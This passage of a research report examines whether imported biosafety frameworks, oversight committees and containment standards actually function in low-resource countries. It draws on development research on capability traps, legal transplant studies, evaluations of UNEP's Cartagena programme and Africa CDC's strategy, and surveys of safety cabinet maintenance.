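| 12 inspections | 240 hours (20 each) | 24 hours (2 each) |
| Training | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| Incidents | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 1,600 hours | 160 hours |

At the end of the year, each university has 80 signed reviews, 12 inspection reports, a training register and an incident log. An auditor who checks only documents will pass both universities.

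With 72 minutes per project, the lecturer may notice that someone plans to grow a dangerous pathogen on an open bench, but probably doesn't have time to read the protocol, look up the strain, question the applicant and check that the room has the equipment listed on the form. University B may therefore get more than a tenth of University A's protection in easy cases, but almost none of it in hard ones.

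The lecturer could instead spend 96 hours on full reviews of the eight most hazardous projects and 40 hours on two proper inspections, leaving 24 hours for incidents. This might well prevent more harm, but 72 projects would have no signature, ten inspection reports would be missing, and University B would fail its audit. The 72 projects would have to stop or go ahead in breach of the rules. The audit therefore gives even an honest lecturer who knows which projects are dangerous a reason to spread the time thinly.

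### More weight than the institution can bear

Suppose an accident somewhere in the country leads the regulator to introduce a new risk form that takes three hours per project. For 80 projects, that is 240 hours. University A's officer would have 15 per cent more work and may need an assistant. At University B, the form alone would take more hours than the lecturer has for the whole job. The lecturer will probably copy last year's answers, and even that will leave less time for reviews and inspections.

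Development researchers call this premature load bearing. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) compares it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge. The scaffolding may look almost exactly like a bridge, but it collapses, and the builders have to start again. The paper defines an organisation's capability as both what it can do in ideal conditions and how much stress it can take before its performance falls. For example, an army that looks impressive on parade may break at the first serious fighting.

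Stress, in this sense, is the gap between what a rule requires of an employee and what is in that employee's interest. A customs officer collecting a low, uniform tax is under little stress. High tariffs with complicated exemptions create much more, because importers will pay to have their goods put in the wrong category and nobody can easily check. In a laboratory, a form for recording whether gloves are in stock causes no stress, while a rule that requires a junior lecturer to refuse the head of department's project causes a lot, even though it may take less time to apply.

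Pritchett and colleagues think compliance can fail suddenly, because each employee's effort depends on what colleagues do. Once enough people have stopped following a rule, those who still follow it look foolish. An organisation may even end up serving a different purpose, such as collecting bribes. They call this pattern of decline a conjecture, and their argument for it rests on examples and analogies, so it is the part of their theory that most needs testing.

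The idea explains why training, the usual remedy, can disappoint. A course improves what staff could do in ideal conditions, but it does not give them more time or make it safer to refuse a senior colleague.

Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how slowly states become more capable. They rescale an index of how well governments function so that Somalia in 2008 scores 1 and Singapore 10, and assume every country started at Somalia's level at independence. Myanmar, independent since 1948, scored 2.5, so it had gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 a year. At that pace, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. When the estimates are averaged over three such indices, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years to reach Singapore's level, and the next 15 about 209.

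These countries are in what the paper calls a capability trap, with little capability and almost no progress. The estimates are generous because they assume that countries started at the level of present-day Somalia, and many were better run than that when they became independent. The indices also record opinions, and nobody knows whether a step from 2 to 3 is as hard as a step from 6 to 7. India's estimate ranges from 29 to 116 years depending on the index. The paper presents the numbers as "illustrative arithmetic", not as predictions.

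Pritchett and colleagues also calculated how long improvement would take at the pace of the 20 countries that had improved fastest. Going from Somalia's level to Singapore's would take about 83 years on average across their measures, and Haiti would reach India's level of government effectiveness in about 22 years. A donor that expects a weak state to have a working biosafety regulator at the end of a five-year project may therefore be asking for faster progress than the best performers have managed. The donor could still hope for a good committee at one university, because these figures describe whole governments and a single institution can improve much sooner.

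### Fear of blame

Compliance culture matters as well as staff time and expertise. University A has 200 hours a year for dealing with incidents, but if the last technician to report a needle injury lost a contract over it, nobody will report anything and the officer will use few of those hours. The log will be empty, and an auditor may take this as a good sign. The Observer Research Foundation suspects that this kind of failure lies behind India's low count of laboratory infections.

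Snyder and colleagues propose that American oversight of risky biological research adopt a "just culture", an idea from aviation safety. A just culture encourages people to report safety problems, and even rewards them for it, while making clear which behaviour is unacceptable. It differs from a blame culture, which holds individuals responsible for every mistake even if the system made the mistake likely, and from a no-blame culture, which holds the system responsible even if someone was reckless.

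Under escalating enforcement, an institution that made an honest mistake would first get help finding the cause, then face penalties if it delayed, refused or kept repeating the mistake. Deliberate or reckless behaviour would be punished immediately. A national reporting system would protect people who report accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Reports could be anonymous as long as someone could still authenticate them, and reporting would not protect anyone from the consequences of negligence or misconduct. The government would also advise laboratories on request, legally protect those that followed the advice, and visit laboratories and listen to their complaints about the rules.

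The evidence for this is suggestive. The US aviation regulator has included just culture in its approach since 2015, and American aviation accident rates have fallen in almost every year of the past decade. But aviation changed in many other ways over the same period, and air crashes are much harder to hide than laboratory infections. Canada, the other model, enforces its laboratory rules cooperatively at first and is a leader in both oversight and research output, though Snyder and colleagues say only that its approach "may help explain" this.

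Both models also have a regulator that can investigate a report and keep its promises. A reporting form is easy to import, but staff will use it only if they believe it will protect them. They may reasonably doubt that at an institution where the biosafety officer answers to the head of department. Someone must also fix the problems they report. If a technician reports a faulty safety cabinet three times and nothing happens, the technician will probably stop reporting it.

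### Signs that a rule is working

To tell whether a safeguard works or exists only on paper, an assessor has to look for effects that are hard to fake with paperwork. The table lists some possible effects and how each could mislead.

| Evidence of form | Evidence of function | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals | Projects that the committee refused or changed, with reasons | Committees can demand trivial changes; good applicants fix problems in advance |
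| An incident log | Near misses that staff reported, and repairs that followed | More reports may mean more danger or more honesty |
| A training register | Staff who pass an unannounced spill drill | Staff may practise only the drill they expect |
| Completed inspection checklists | Faults that inspectors found, with dates of repair | Inspectors may record only faults that are easy to fix |
| Annual reports to the regulator | Questions that the regulator sent back | Questions may concern only missing pages |

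An institution could fake any one of these indicators, but faking several is harder because they have to agree with each other and with what technicians tell a visitor in private. A committee that approved all 80 of its projects unchanged might have had excellent applicants, but that is hard to believe if the same institution has reported no near misses in five years and its staff cannot find the spill kit.

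Some institutions publish such evidence themselves. According to Snyder and colleagues, the University of Texas Medical Branch has kept a public database of every potential exposure in its research laboratories since 2002. Meyer and Rowan would expect the opposite, because a decoupled organisation avoids collecting such data.

Paying for results is risky in biosafety. Pritchett and colleagues are drawn to "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target and the donor pays for progress towards it, by whatever means the government chooses. This could work if the target were the number of children who can read. But if a donor paid for a low number of laboratory accidents, it would reward staff for not reporting them. A better target would be something outsiders can measure directly, such as the share of safety cabinets that pass an airflow test.

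### Can a copied form gain substance?

The main objection to this argument is that institutions may learn by imitation. A committee that starts as a formality gives its members a reason to meet, a budget line and a legal right to ask questions, and in ten years it may be providing real oversight. A framework that looks performative soon after adoption may therefore just need time, and if institutions wait for capacity before adopting one, that capacity may never develop.

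Terence Wood, a development researcher who had worked for New Zealand's aid programme, made a version of this case in *Isomorphic mimicry* (Devpolicy Blog, 2011). He admired *Capability Traps?* but thought it too gloomy, because health and education were improving in most of the least developed countries, even where governance scores barely moved. He suggested that copied ministries might govern well enough for such progress, even if they didn't govern well, and that giving up on them could do harm. Alternatively, vaccines and other cheap technologies may have improved health without much help from the ministries.

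Pritchett and colleagues accept that some practices, such as hand-washing, work even if the people copying them do not understand why. Biosafety has many such practices. A needle bin, for example, prevents injuries whether or not the user has read the manual. Pritchett and colleagues' complaint is about work that needs many separate judgements, such as teaching, policing or deciding court cases. Reviewing a research project also needs such judgements.

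Law provides the longest test of whether copied institutions come to work. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, studied 49 countries, most of which got their formal legal systems from Europe in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. They classed ten countries as origins, which had developed their own systems, and 11 as receptive transplants, which had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had populations that already knew its basic principles. The other 28 were unreceptive transplants. Japan was receptive because its reformers compared several foreign models, introduced Western law gradually through the courts and left room for local custom. Colombia, which was unreceptive, copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly, and the few changes it made showed little understanding of what the rules were for.

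Berkowitz and colleagues then compared how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using survey ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption and the security of contracts and property. After allowing for the type of law and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, they found that unreceptive transplants scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the origins, while receptive transplants were statistically indistinguishable from them. With ratings from 1997–98, the gap between unreceptive transplants and origins was 0.87 standard deviations. They call this gap the transplant effect.

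In 19 of 22 comparisons, legal protection for shareholders and creditors did not differ significantly between the categories of origin and transplant. The countries had similar rules on paper but very different results, which is what Namdeo fears for safety frameworks.

These findings are strong evidence that time alone is not enough, since many of the unreceptive countries had had a century or more to adapt to their laws. But imported laws can succeed, as 11 countries imported their law and ended up with institutions as good as the originals. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people use a law when they understand it, which creates demand for good courts and lawyers, and these then improve the law.

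The researchers' judgements about which countries were receptive are open to argument, although the result held when they reclassified several doubtful cases. Eighteen of the 21 origins and receptive transplants belonged to the OECD, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of reception from everything else that rich countries share. Former British colonies with mass European settlement, such as Australia, counted as receptive because the settlers already knew English law, but they also had other advantages. The study compares countries over a single period, so it cannot show whether the unreceptive ones were catching up.

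There are also exceptions. *The Viability of Transplanted Law* (1997) examined a foreign investment code in Kazakhstan that neither came from the country's culture nor fitted it. The prevailing theory predicted that people would reject the code, but they accepted it. The article argues that law also shapes culture, which is what defenders of imported frameworks hope. However, this was an early verdict on one code, and acceptance does not show that the code produced good results. The people with most reason to use a foreign investment code are foreign investors and their lawyers, who probably knew such laws from elsewhere. If so, the case fits the transplant theory better than it first appears to.

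The closest evidence from laboratories comes from the biosafety course for people from 22 countries. Afterwards, laboratories that set up a safety committee improved by 55 percentage points, and those that never had one improved by 33. The survey was small and limited, but this is roughly what we would expect if a new committee could be a first step. Someone at each of these laboratories had also just been trained in what a committee is for, an advantage that many imported committees lack.

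Together, these studies suggest that a copied rule is more likely to become more than paperwork if the people who must apply it helped adapt it, or at least understand its purpose. The work must also fit the hours and authority they have, and somebody outside must care about more than the documents. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or investing heavily in information and training before adopting the law. Importers of safety frameworks often pass the rule first and promise the training later.

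## What happened when biosafety laws and oversight bodies were exported?

In June 2001 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began helping developing countries draft biosafety rules, using the same international outline in each, and 123 countries eventually took part. Twenty years later Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, produced its own biosafety strategy, starting by asking member states in each region about their priorities. If imported rules fail mainly because outsiders wrote them, the African strategy should have worked better than UNEP's program.

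### One outline for 123 countries

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on moving living modified organisms between countries, in 2000. Most of the organisms released under it are genetically modified (GM) crops, so "biosafety" has a narrower meaning in the treaty than in a laboratory manual. Every country that joins must have laws and officials able to decide whether to let such organisms in. Some countries already had these, while others had to set them up from scratch.

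*Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) puts the programme's total cost at about $47 million. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, supplied $33.9 million, and nearly all the rest came from UNEP and the participating countries. In return, each country was to produce a national biosafety framework, a package of policy, law, administrative procedures and technical tools.

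In each country, a national agency ran the work with a coordinator and a committee, which in some places consulted campaign groups and companies. They followed UNEP's toolkit, first taking an inventory of existing laws, experts and biotechnology, then holding consultations, then drafting the framework. The framework had to cover responsible institutions, legal rules, the handling of applications, monitoring and enforcement, and public participation.

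The plan gave each country 18 months. Watts (2016), in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, a review for the GEF's evaluation office, reports that spending inside each country ranged from $100,000 to $200,000 and averaged $137,000. If that average held for all 123 countries, the total would be about half of the GEF's money. Another third went to administration.

$137,000 could probably pay for consultants, some workshops and a draft law, but it could not fund a regulator for long. The programme's goal shrank accordingly, and Watts cites an earlier finding that UNEP had come to aim only for completed drafts rather than for mechanisms in place.

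That finding comes from a 2005 evaluation, carried out while the programme was still running. The evaluators visited 11 countries, reviewed 38 completed frameworks and held interviews. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, the programme had helped countries ratify the treaty quickly, but the national projects had underestimated how complicated local conditions were and had too few resources. The GEF Evaluation Office's *Signposts* (2006) describes the training in risk assessment as mostly general and introductory. Few countries had connected biosafety to their existing systems for managing other risks.

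The common approach worked well in countries that already had some knowledge of biosafety, but the 2005 evaluation, quoted by Risoli and Niggebrügge, found that "it was much less effective where the need for support was greater". No official finding in this record comes closer to Namdeo's claim. The evaluation may understate the problem, because the countries that had finished their frameworks by 2005 were probably among the better prepared.

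### From draft to working system

Risoli and Niggebrügge scored a sample of 37 frameworks for quality. They rated 23 as moderately satisfactory or better, but only four of those as highly satisfactory. They rated the other 14 as moderately unsatisfactory or worse. So most countries in the sample had a usable written framework.

Far fewer had implemented one. The two evaluators, who admit they are generalising, estimate that 25 to 30 per cent of countries had moved steadily towards implementation and another 25 to 30 per cent had taken no significant steps. The remaining 40 to 50 per cent were in between. Typically, these countries had passed a law and named an authority but had no detailed regulations or procedures for handling applications. If these shares hold for all 123 countries, between 31 and 37 were on their way to a working system 15 years after the programme began.

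The last ten countries to join appeared to do worse. Watts found that only three of them, Azerbaijan, Chad and Thailand, had developed frameworks with the money approved for this phase. The final progress review had rated the outcomes highly satisfactory, UNEP's evaluation rated them satisfactory, and Watts rated them unsatisfactory. The ratings are not strictly comparable, because UNEP's evaluation covered the whole programme. The other seven countries did not necessarily fail. Brazil, for instance, passed its own biosafety law in 2005.

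The treaty's own reviews cover all the Parties, including rich ones that never needed help. Of the 143 Parties that filed national reports by the end of 2011, 52 said they had a full regulatory framework and 56 said they had part of one. But 26 of the reports came from the European Union and its members, according to the *Analysis of information on the status of implementation of the Protocol* (2012) by the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the Protocol's parent treaty. If all 26 had full frameworks, only 26 of the other 117 Parties did, or 22 per cent.

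The main figures since then are as follows.

| Date | Countries covered | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 143 Parties that filed reports | 36% had a full framework, 39% had part of one |
| 2016 | Countries in UNEP's programme | 25–30% moving steadily, 40–50% part of the way, 25–30% well behind |
| 2022 | All Parties | About half had all the necessary measures |
| June 2026 | All Parties (about 173) | 26 under review for not adopting the necessary measures |

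These rows do not form a clean trend because they count different things in different groups of countries. Most of the figures are also self-reported by governments. In 2011, 67 of the 143 Parties admitted that their information in the treaty's public database was incomplete or out of date.

The 2022 figure comes from a decision by the Parties, CBD's *Assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Protocol* (2022). They noted "with grave concern" that few countries had a complete set of measures and that this had changed little since their previous evaluation. Yet almost all Parties had permanent staff for biosafety, and about three quarters had rules on contained use, such as work in laboratories. "Permanent staff" may mean a single official in an environment ministry. Even so, many countries had staff in place before their law was complete, and we would expect the reverse if governments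 were simply copying texts.

The most recent account is the CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), from June 2026. The committee, which reviews whether Parties meet their obligations, was pleased that 78 per cent of Parties had filed their latest national report and that every country in a position to name a contact for the public database had done so. However, it saw "only limited progress" on the duty to adopt laws and other measures. Eighteen Parties had submitted plans for meeting this duty, and eight more had been asked for a plan but had not submitted one. A few of these 26 had recently made progress. Kyrgyzstan, for example, reported that it had adopted a biosafety law.

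Seven other Parties had reported having partial measures but had published either nothing or only the framework from UNEP's programme. One of them is Chad, whose framework came out of the ten-country phase and was rated moderately unsatisfactory in 2008. Eighteen years later, Chad has published nothing else.

Isomorphic mimicry explains part of this record, since countries have done best on the duties that are easiest to count. But it doesn't explain the sizeable minority of countries that lack both the law and the practice. Their problem differs from the one that worried Namdeo, which was institutions that have rules and do not follow them.

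It is also unclear how well the completed systems work. According to Risoli and Niggebrügge, many had yet to be tested on real applications to use modified organisms.

### A strategy written with member states

Africa CDC launched its biosafety initiative in Addis Ababa in 2019, consulted the continent's regions on priorities until 2020, and in 2021 completed a strategy covering dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that handle them (Masuku, 2025, *Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative*). The agency planned to build up its own biosafety unit, set up a working group in each of five regions, write a continental legal framework, certify institutions that handle the most dangerous agents, train and certify professionals, and strengthen national laboratories.

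Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* describes what happened when biosafety laws and oversight bodies were exported. Between April and June 2025, the evaluators surveyed 199 people and heard from another 98 in interviews and focus groups, covering 53 of the African Union's 55 member states. They also reviewed documents and compared the results with 69 indicators.

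The parts that Africa CDC could organise itself went fairly well. All five working groups were running and had held 100 meetings between them. African heads of state had adopted the legal framework. The training programme had certified 315 professionals at its first level, and 45 had started the second.

Progress was much slower wherever a national government or a laboratory had to act. Eight countries had compared their existing laws with the framework, and seven had drawn up roadmaps and trained people to draft legislation. A few countries, including Zimbabwe and Botswana, had begun turning the framework into national law. Only four institutions had been certified, although the programme had trained 45 assessors. The 315 certified professionals amount to roughly six per member state.

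Africa CDC was meant to support weak national institutions, but its biosafety unit was also overstretched, with only 40 per cent of its planned staff.

The evaluators traced the slow progress to weak political commitment, unclear legal mandates, poor coordination and underfunding, with heavy reliance on donors. They also found that institutions' readiness varied widely and that language barriers kept some people out. Many countries had not brought the newly trained staff into their public services. Training worked best when mentoring and further evaluation followed it.

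These findings need some caution because Africa CDC published the evaluation of its own strategy, its staff reviewed the draft, and many respondents had worked on the programme or stood to benefit from it. The praise is therefore less reliable than the criticism, which the agency had little reason to invent. Most of the results are also counts of meetings, certificates and documents, which do not show whether laboratory workers are now less likely to catch an infection at work.

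Africa CDC has responded with a second strategy, for 2026 to 2030. It again consulted governments, including those of North Africa at a meeting in Tunis. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), which works with the agency on biosafety, describes that meeting in *Africa CDC Concludes North Africa Regional Consultative Meeting*. *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* (Ngailo, 2026) lists seven priority areas, including governance, the workforce, law and sustainable financing. The emphasis moves from building regional structures to getting countries to own and pay for their systems. The strategy now also covers AI and cyber-biosecurity, the protection of biological data and equipment from digital attack.

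More than 650 professionals have trained and gained certificates since 2022, according to Ngailo. This is about twice the evaluation's figure, partly because another year had passed, though the two totals may count different courses. Neither total measures whether countries can use their new capacity against biological threats, which Talkmore Maruta, ASLM's director of programmes, said at the launch was the real measure.

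The evaluators had asked for predictable funding in national budgets, biosafety duties in the mandates of national health institutes, and career paths for the people already trained. These recommendations fit the problems they found. But Africa CDC cannot pass a national budget or create a post in a health ministry, so the new strategy depends even more than the old one on decisions by national governments.

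### Did local authorship close the gap?

The two programmes had different subjects and authors, but they stalled in much the same place.

| | UNEP's Cartagena programme | Africa CDC's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | GM organisms, mainly crops | Dangerous pathogens and laboratories |
| Origin of the common outline | A global treaty and a UN programme | A regional agency that consulted its members |
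| Who has to make it national law | Each government | Each government |
| What most countries achieved or joined | Draft frameworks, official contacts, reports | Regional working groups, a continental legal framework |
| What few countries achieved | Complete systems with secure funding | National laws, certified institutions |

On this evidence, having local people write the rules mostly moved the gap between writing them and putting them into practice. In UNEP's programme, the gap was between a national draft and a working national system. In Africa CDC's, it came one step earlier, between a continental text and national law. A minister in Malawi who took no part in the consultations may well see a framework from Addis Ababa as another text from outside.

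The distinction between imported and local rules is also imprecise. National committees wrote the Cartagena frameworks using an outline from UNEP. Africa CDC's strategy relied on money and technical support from partners that included the Canadian foreign ministry, the World Bank and two US agencies, one of them in the Department of Defense. If donors influenced which of the strategy's six priorities moved fastest, African institutions did not fully control the strategy, even though they wrote it.

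A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Cartagena figures cover a quarter of a century, while Africa CDC's framework has existed for only a few years. Four years into its programme, UNEP could show evaluators at least 38 completed national frameworks, whereas Africa CDC had helped to produce seven roadmaps by 2025. But UNEP had money for every participating country to write a draft, and many of those drafts went no further. Africa CDC's slower start may produce better results if the seven countries finish the work they have begun.

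Involving local people seems to have helped with the parts of the work they controlled. Andrew Kibuuka, who chairs the East African working group, said at the 2026 launch that the groups had succeeded because their members were practitioners who knew conditions on the ground. He was not a neutral judge, but the evaluators also counted the groups among the strategy's most durable achievements. This fits the earlier finding by Berkowitz and colleagues that imported law works better where people adapt it or already understand it. In their successful cases, though, people adapted the law within one country's legal system, and Africa CDC cannot do that for 55 legal systems at once.

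During treaty talks in 2025 on new guidance for assessing the risks of modified organisms, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia wanted to concentrate on building capacity instead of adding more guidance, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that follows the negotiations. Egypt and Morocco supported more guidance. The split makes sense if the countries differ in what they lack, since a regulator needs trained assessors to use better guidance.

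### Other explanations for weak implementation

Namdeo argues that the rules demand more than institutions can supply. Some governments may also have little interest in the subject. The CBD's 2012 analysis suggested that a country's interest in biotechnology affects the priority it gives to regulating it. A small island with no biotechnology laboratories and no applications to import GM seed has more pressing work for its few lawyers than drafting a biosafety act.

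The 2026 compliance cases support this. Kuwait and the Bahamas are among the Parties that repeatedly ignored requests for a plan, and Oman had sent no update on its plan since 2024. None of these countries is poor, so a general lack of money is an unlikely reason for their inaction. The Compliance Committee also recognised that technical staff can help draft a law but cannot control whether it passes, so its members want the treaty's senior officials to raise the matter with senior politicians.

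Low priority also makes it harder to interpret the 2005 finding that countries with earlier experience did best. Those countries had more expertise, but they had probably acquired it because they were already interested in biotechnology. Either the expertise or the interest could explain why they made better use of the support, and the evaluations do not separate the two.

Disputes over GM crops must have delayed biosafety laws in some countries. Environment ministries, farm ministries, seed companies and campaigners often want different things from a biosafety law, and some want no GM crops at all. Risoli and Niggebrügge describe conflicting interests, changes of government and members of parliament who knew little about the subject. Even a fully funded regulator with excellent scientists would have had to wait for politicians to agree.

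Disputes over crops cannot be the whole explanation for slow progress on national laws, because Africa CDC's framework for dangerous pathogens, which doesn't involve those disputes, has also been slow to become national law. The framework is still fairly new, though, which weakens the comparison.

Dependence on donors is better supported as a general cause because it appears in both programmes. More than 120 countries received help to draft their Cartagena frameworks, but at the time of the 2005 evaluation only 12 had projects to implement them. Of the 37 countries that Risoli and Niggebrügge sampled, 11 reported a mechanism for funding biosafety from the national budget, eight reported having one to some extent, 13 said they had none, and five did not answer. By 2022 fewer Parties than before had funding from outside their national budgets, so many regulators could not count on donors either.

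Watts reports no correlation between how much UNEP's programme spent in a country and the quality of that country's framework. This is only weak evidence that money makes no difference, because all the countries received fairly similar amounts and the programme may have spent more where the work was going badly. It does suggest that most of the countries did not need another $50,000 for drafting.

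Donor dependence is also hard to treat as an alternative to Namdeo's explanation, because money is part of governance capacity. A regulator that stops work when a grant ends had capacity only while the donor paid for it. Political priority overlaps with capacity too, since a government that cares about biosafety can decide to pay for inspectors. Some countries could not afford inspectors even if they wanted them, but Kuwait presumably could.

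The Protocol's fifth review, which began in 2026, may help show whether countries without biosafety laws lack money or political will. CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* includes a question, with no earlier baseline, about whether each Party's national budget provides adequate resources for biosafety. Parties that answer yes but still have no law are more likely to lack political will than money.

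## Can laboratories in low-resource settings keep to containment standards written for rich ones?

Laboratories often adopt foreign safety standards long before their governments pass a law. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Report on the Status of EDPLN BSL-3 in Select Countries* (2016) covers 13 laboratories in 11 African countries that test for dangerous pathogens such as Ebola virus. All 13 said they followed WHO's biosafety manual, but only one of the 11 countries had its own standards for designing and running a BSL-3 laboratory. The report warns that most of the detailed specifications come from well-resourced countries and may be impractical where money, infrastructure and trained staff are short.

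### What high containment needs every year

A BSL-3 laboratory has several layers of protection. Fans draw air out to keep the pressure inside lower than in the corridor, so air flows inwards when someone opens a door. The extracted air usually passes through a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter, which traps microbes. Staff enter through an anteroom and handle dangerous samples inside a safety cabinet with its own fan and filters. Waste goes through an autoclave, which kills microbes with pressurised steam.

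Each layer has running needs, and each can fail without looking any different.

| Part | What it needs every year | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Inward airflow | Steady power, a backup generator, servicing of fans and pressure gauges | The fans run too weakly to hold the pressure |
| Filtered exhaust | Leak tests and new filters | A small tear lets microbes through |
| Safety cabinet | Tests by a trained engineer with calibrated instruments | The fan and light work, but the filter leaks or the airflow is out of balance |
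| Autoclave | Power, water, new seals and tests that it kills microbes | The cycle finishes without reaching the right temperature |

A hospital laboratory may have a sound building, a trained team and a good manual, but a torn exhaust filter in its only safety cabinet. A technician who shakes a tuberculosis culture in that cabinet may send bacteria into the room. If the other layers of protection work, inward airflow still protects people in the corridor, and a respirator may protect the technician. But a power cut stops the fans in both the room and the cabinet, so a laboratory without reliable backup power can lose two layers at once. A visitor the next morning could not tell from the doors, warning signs and equipment that this had happened.

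Richer research systems have such failures too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) links a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment facility. It also links a 2019 outbreak of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the Chinese city of Lanzhou to expired disinfectant. Health officials there had counted more than 10,000 cases by the end of November 2020.

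### Who tests the safety cabinets?

The safety cabinet is the layer of containment closest to the worker, and researchers have measured its upkeep better than that of the other layers. The most common type, Class II, draws air in at the front to protect the user and blows filtered air down over the sample to keep it clean. An engineer has to test both flows and check the filters for leaks, ideally every year.

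In 2013 Thailand had an estimated 600 biological safety cabinets that needed annual certification, and one engineer accredited by NSF International, the American body that sets a widely used standard. *A Biological Safety Cabinet Certification Program* (Whistler, Kaewpan and Blacksell, 2016) describes an effort to train more. Each test takes at least half a day, so testing all 600 cabinets would take at least 300 working days a year, not counting travel or repairs. Local distributors charged $300 to $500 per cabinet, or $180,000 to $300,000 a year for the whole country.

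Between 2013 and 2015 the programme tested 163 cabinets in Thailand, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. At the start, between 50 and 70 per cent failed. Most failures involved filter leaks, which a user cannot see. Replacing a filter means fumigating the cabinet first, and a new filter could take three months to arrive. Failure rates fell among cabinets that engineers tested regularly. The programme did not choose its cabinets at random, so the figures may not hold for the whole region, and a failed test does not mean anybody became infected.

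The training also shows how a foreign standard can set the wrong requirements. To qualify, candidates had to submit reports on five tests of Type B cabinets, a design that laboratories outside North America seldom use. The Thai trainees had access to three of these cabinets, so they tested the same ones several times. Cambodia had none, so its two trainees had to travel to Thailand. The examination was in English, and both Cambodians failed the written and practical parts. Training and equipment cost about $60,000 per candidate, as much as 200 commercial tests.

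NSF has since adapted its requirements for people outside North America. Under its *Basic Accreditation Program*, NSF uses loaned or donated instruments and sends examiners to the country where the training takes place. It recommends the more demanding accreditation for engineers who regularly test Type B cabinets. The change makes qualification cheaper, but engineers must still know how to test the cabinets that local laboratories own.

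Other obstacles have lasted longer. *Certification of Biosafety Cabinets*, from the international federation of biosafety associations IFBA, reports that in November 2019 Southeast Asian trainees were still describing high prices, scarce test equipment, missing spare parts and countries with no complete list of their cabinets. In *National Biosafety Management System*, Orelle, Nikiema and colleagues (2021) advise governments to begin by counting their cabinets and finding out why any earlier certification scheme failed. Governments can then estimate the annual cost before they train engineers or buy instruments.

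Surveys elsewhere have found similar gaps. *Diagnostic Capacity for Fungal Infections in Tertiary Hospitals in Nigeria and Ghana* reports an audit of nine large hospital laboratories in 2022 and 2023. Two had a working Class II cabinet, and two more had cabinets that had failed inspection or were overdue for it. *Implementation of the laboratory strategic framework to strengthen health laboratory services* reports that in 2022, seven countries (33 per cent) in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region had certified organisations regularly maintaining cabinets at every relevant level of the laboratory system.

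Unlike these surveys, one by the World Organisation for Animal Health can show whether rich laboratories do better, because it asked veterinary laboratories in 136 countries the same questions. *Global Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratory Equipment Management and Sustainability* (Lasley, Appiah and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, which date from 2019. Laboratories in low-income countries said that 74 per cent of their equipment was not properly maintained, compared with 16 per cent in high-income countries. For the most common kind of Class II cabinet, the share not properly maintained was 41 per cent in Africa, 25 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, and 8 per cent in Europe.

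This is some of the best evidence for Namdeo's argument, but it is self-reported and covers equipment rather than behaviour. Income also does not fully explain the differences, since the figure for the same cabinets was 40 per cent in the Americas and 88 per cent in the Middle East.

In-house expertise did not solve the problem. Laboratories in low-income countries were the most likely to have their own staff able to service equipment, yet their equipment was in the worst condition. They were also the least likely to find a service company in the country. Laboratories everywhere named the price of servicing, small budgets and the lack of local companies as the main barriers, and even trained staff need money for parts such as filters.

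### Donated laboratories

A donor usually pays to build a high-containment laboratory, leaving the recipient to pay for its upkeep every year. Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, point out that such laboratories need continual spending on staff, equipment, infrastructure and certification. If, for illustration, upkeep came to a tenth of the construction cost each year, the recipient would have spent as much as the donor after ten years.

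In the African survey, eight of the 13 laboratories received foreign money. All 13 reported having a maintenance plan, but four had no specific budget for it. Ten said they were inspected regularly, yet none had a government inspector. These answers came mostly from the laboratories themselves, and WHO sent teams to only three of them.

The scientists' answers about standards were less reliable than they first appeared, because they had inferred them from the builder's nationality. Later discussions revealed that only the construction companies knew which guidelines they had used to design the laboratories. When outside contractors came to certify a laboratory or its cabinets, staff often did not know which standard the contractors were applying. Without knowing the standard, a scientist cannot easily tell whether a repair has restored the protection the designer intended.

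In some places, existing buildings may be unsuitable for a high-containment laboratory. *Diagnostic system strengthening for drug resistant tuberculosis in Nigeria* describes a project that tried several times to convert existing buildings, but there were doubts that they could withstand the negative pressure required. An American company then built a BSL-3 laboratory in two shipping containers, which arrived in the city of Zaria in 2010. Prefabrication avoids the need to convert a building, but the laboratory still needs power, filters and engineers, and the specialists who know the design may be as far away as Florida.

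Donors and scientists discussed these problems at a workshop on laboratories in poorer countries, held by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The workshop's report, *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019), records the views of individual participants, not a joint finding. They thought electricity was perhaps the most important resource for a new laboratory, and advised donors to check past power cuts and voltage changes before designing one. Recipients are rarely ready to take over after the usual three to five years of planning, construction and start-up, so some participants suggested that donors plan for 10 to 15 years, and pointed to Japan's decades-long support for Zambia.

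Participants also said the level labels cause a problem, because a government may ask for a BSL-3 laboratory for the prestige of the name even if simpler facilities would meet its needs. Several believed that donors should provide only the simpler laboratory in such cases. Nobody at the workshop argued that poor countries should never have high-containment laboratories.

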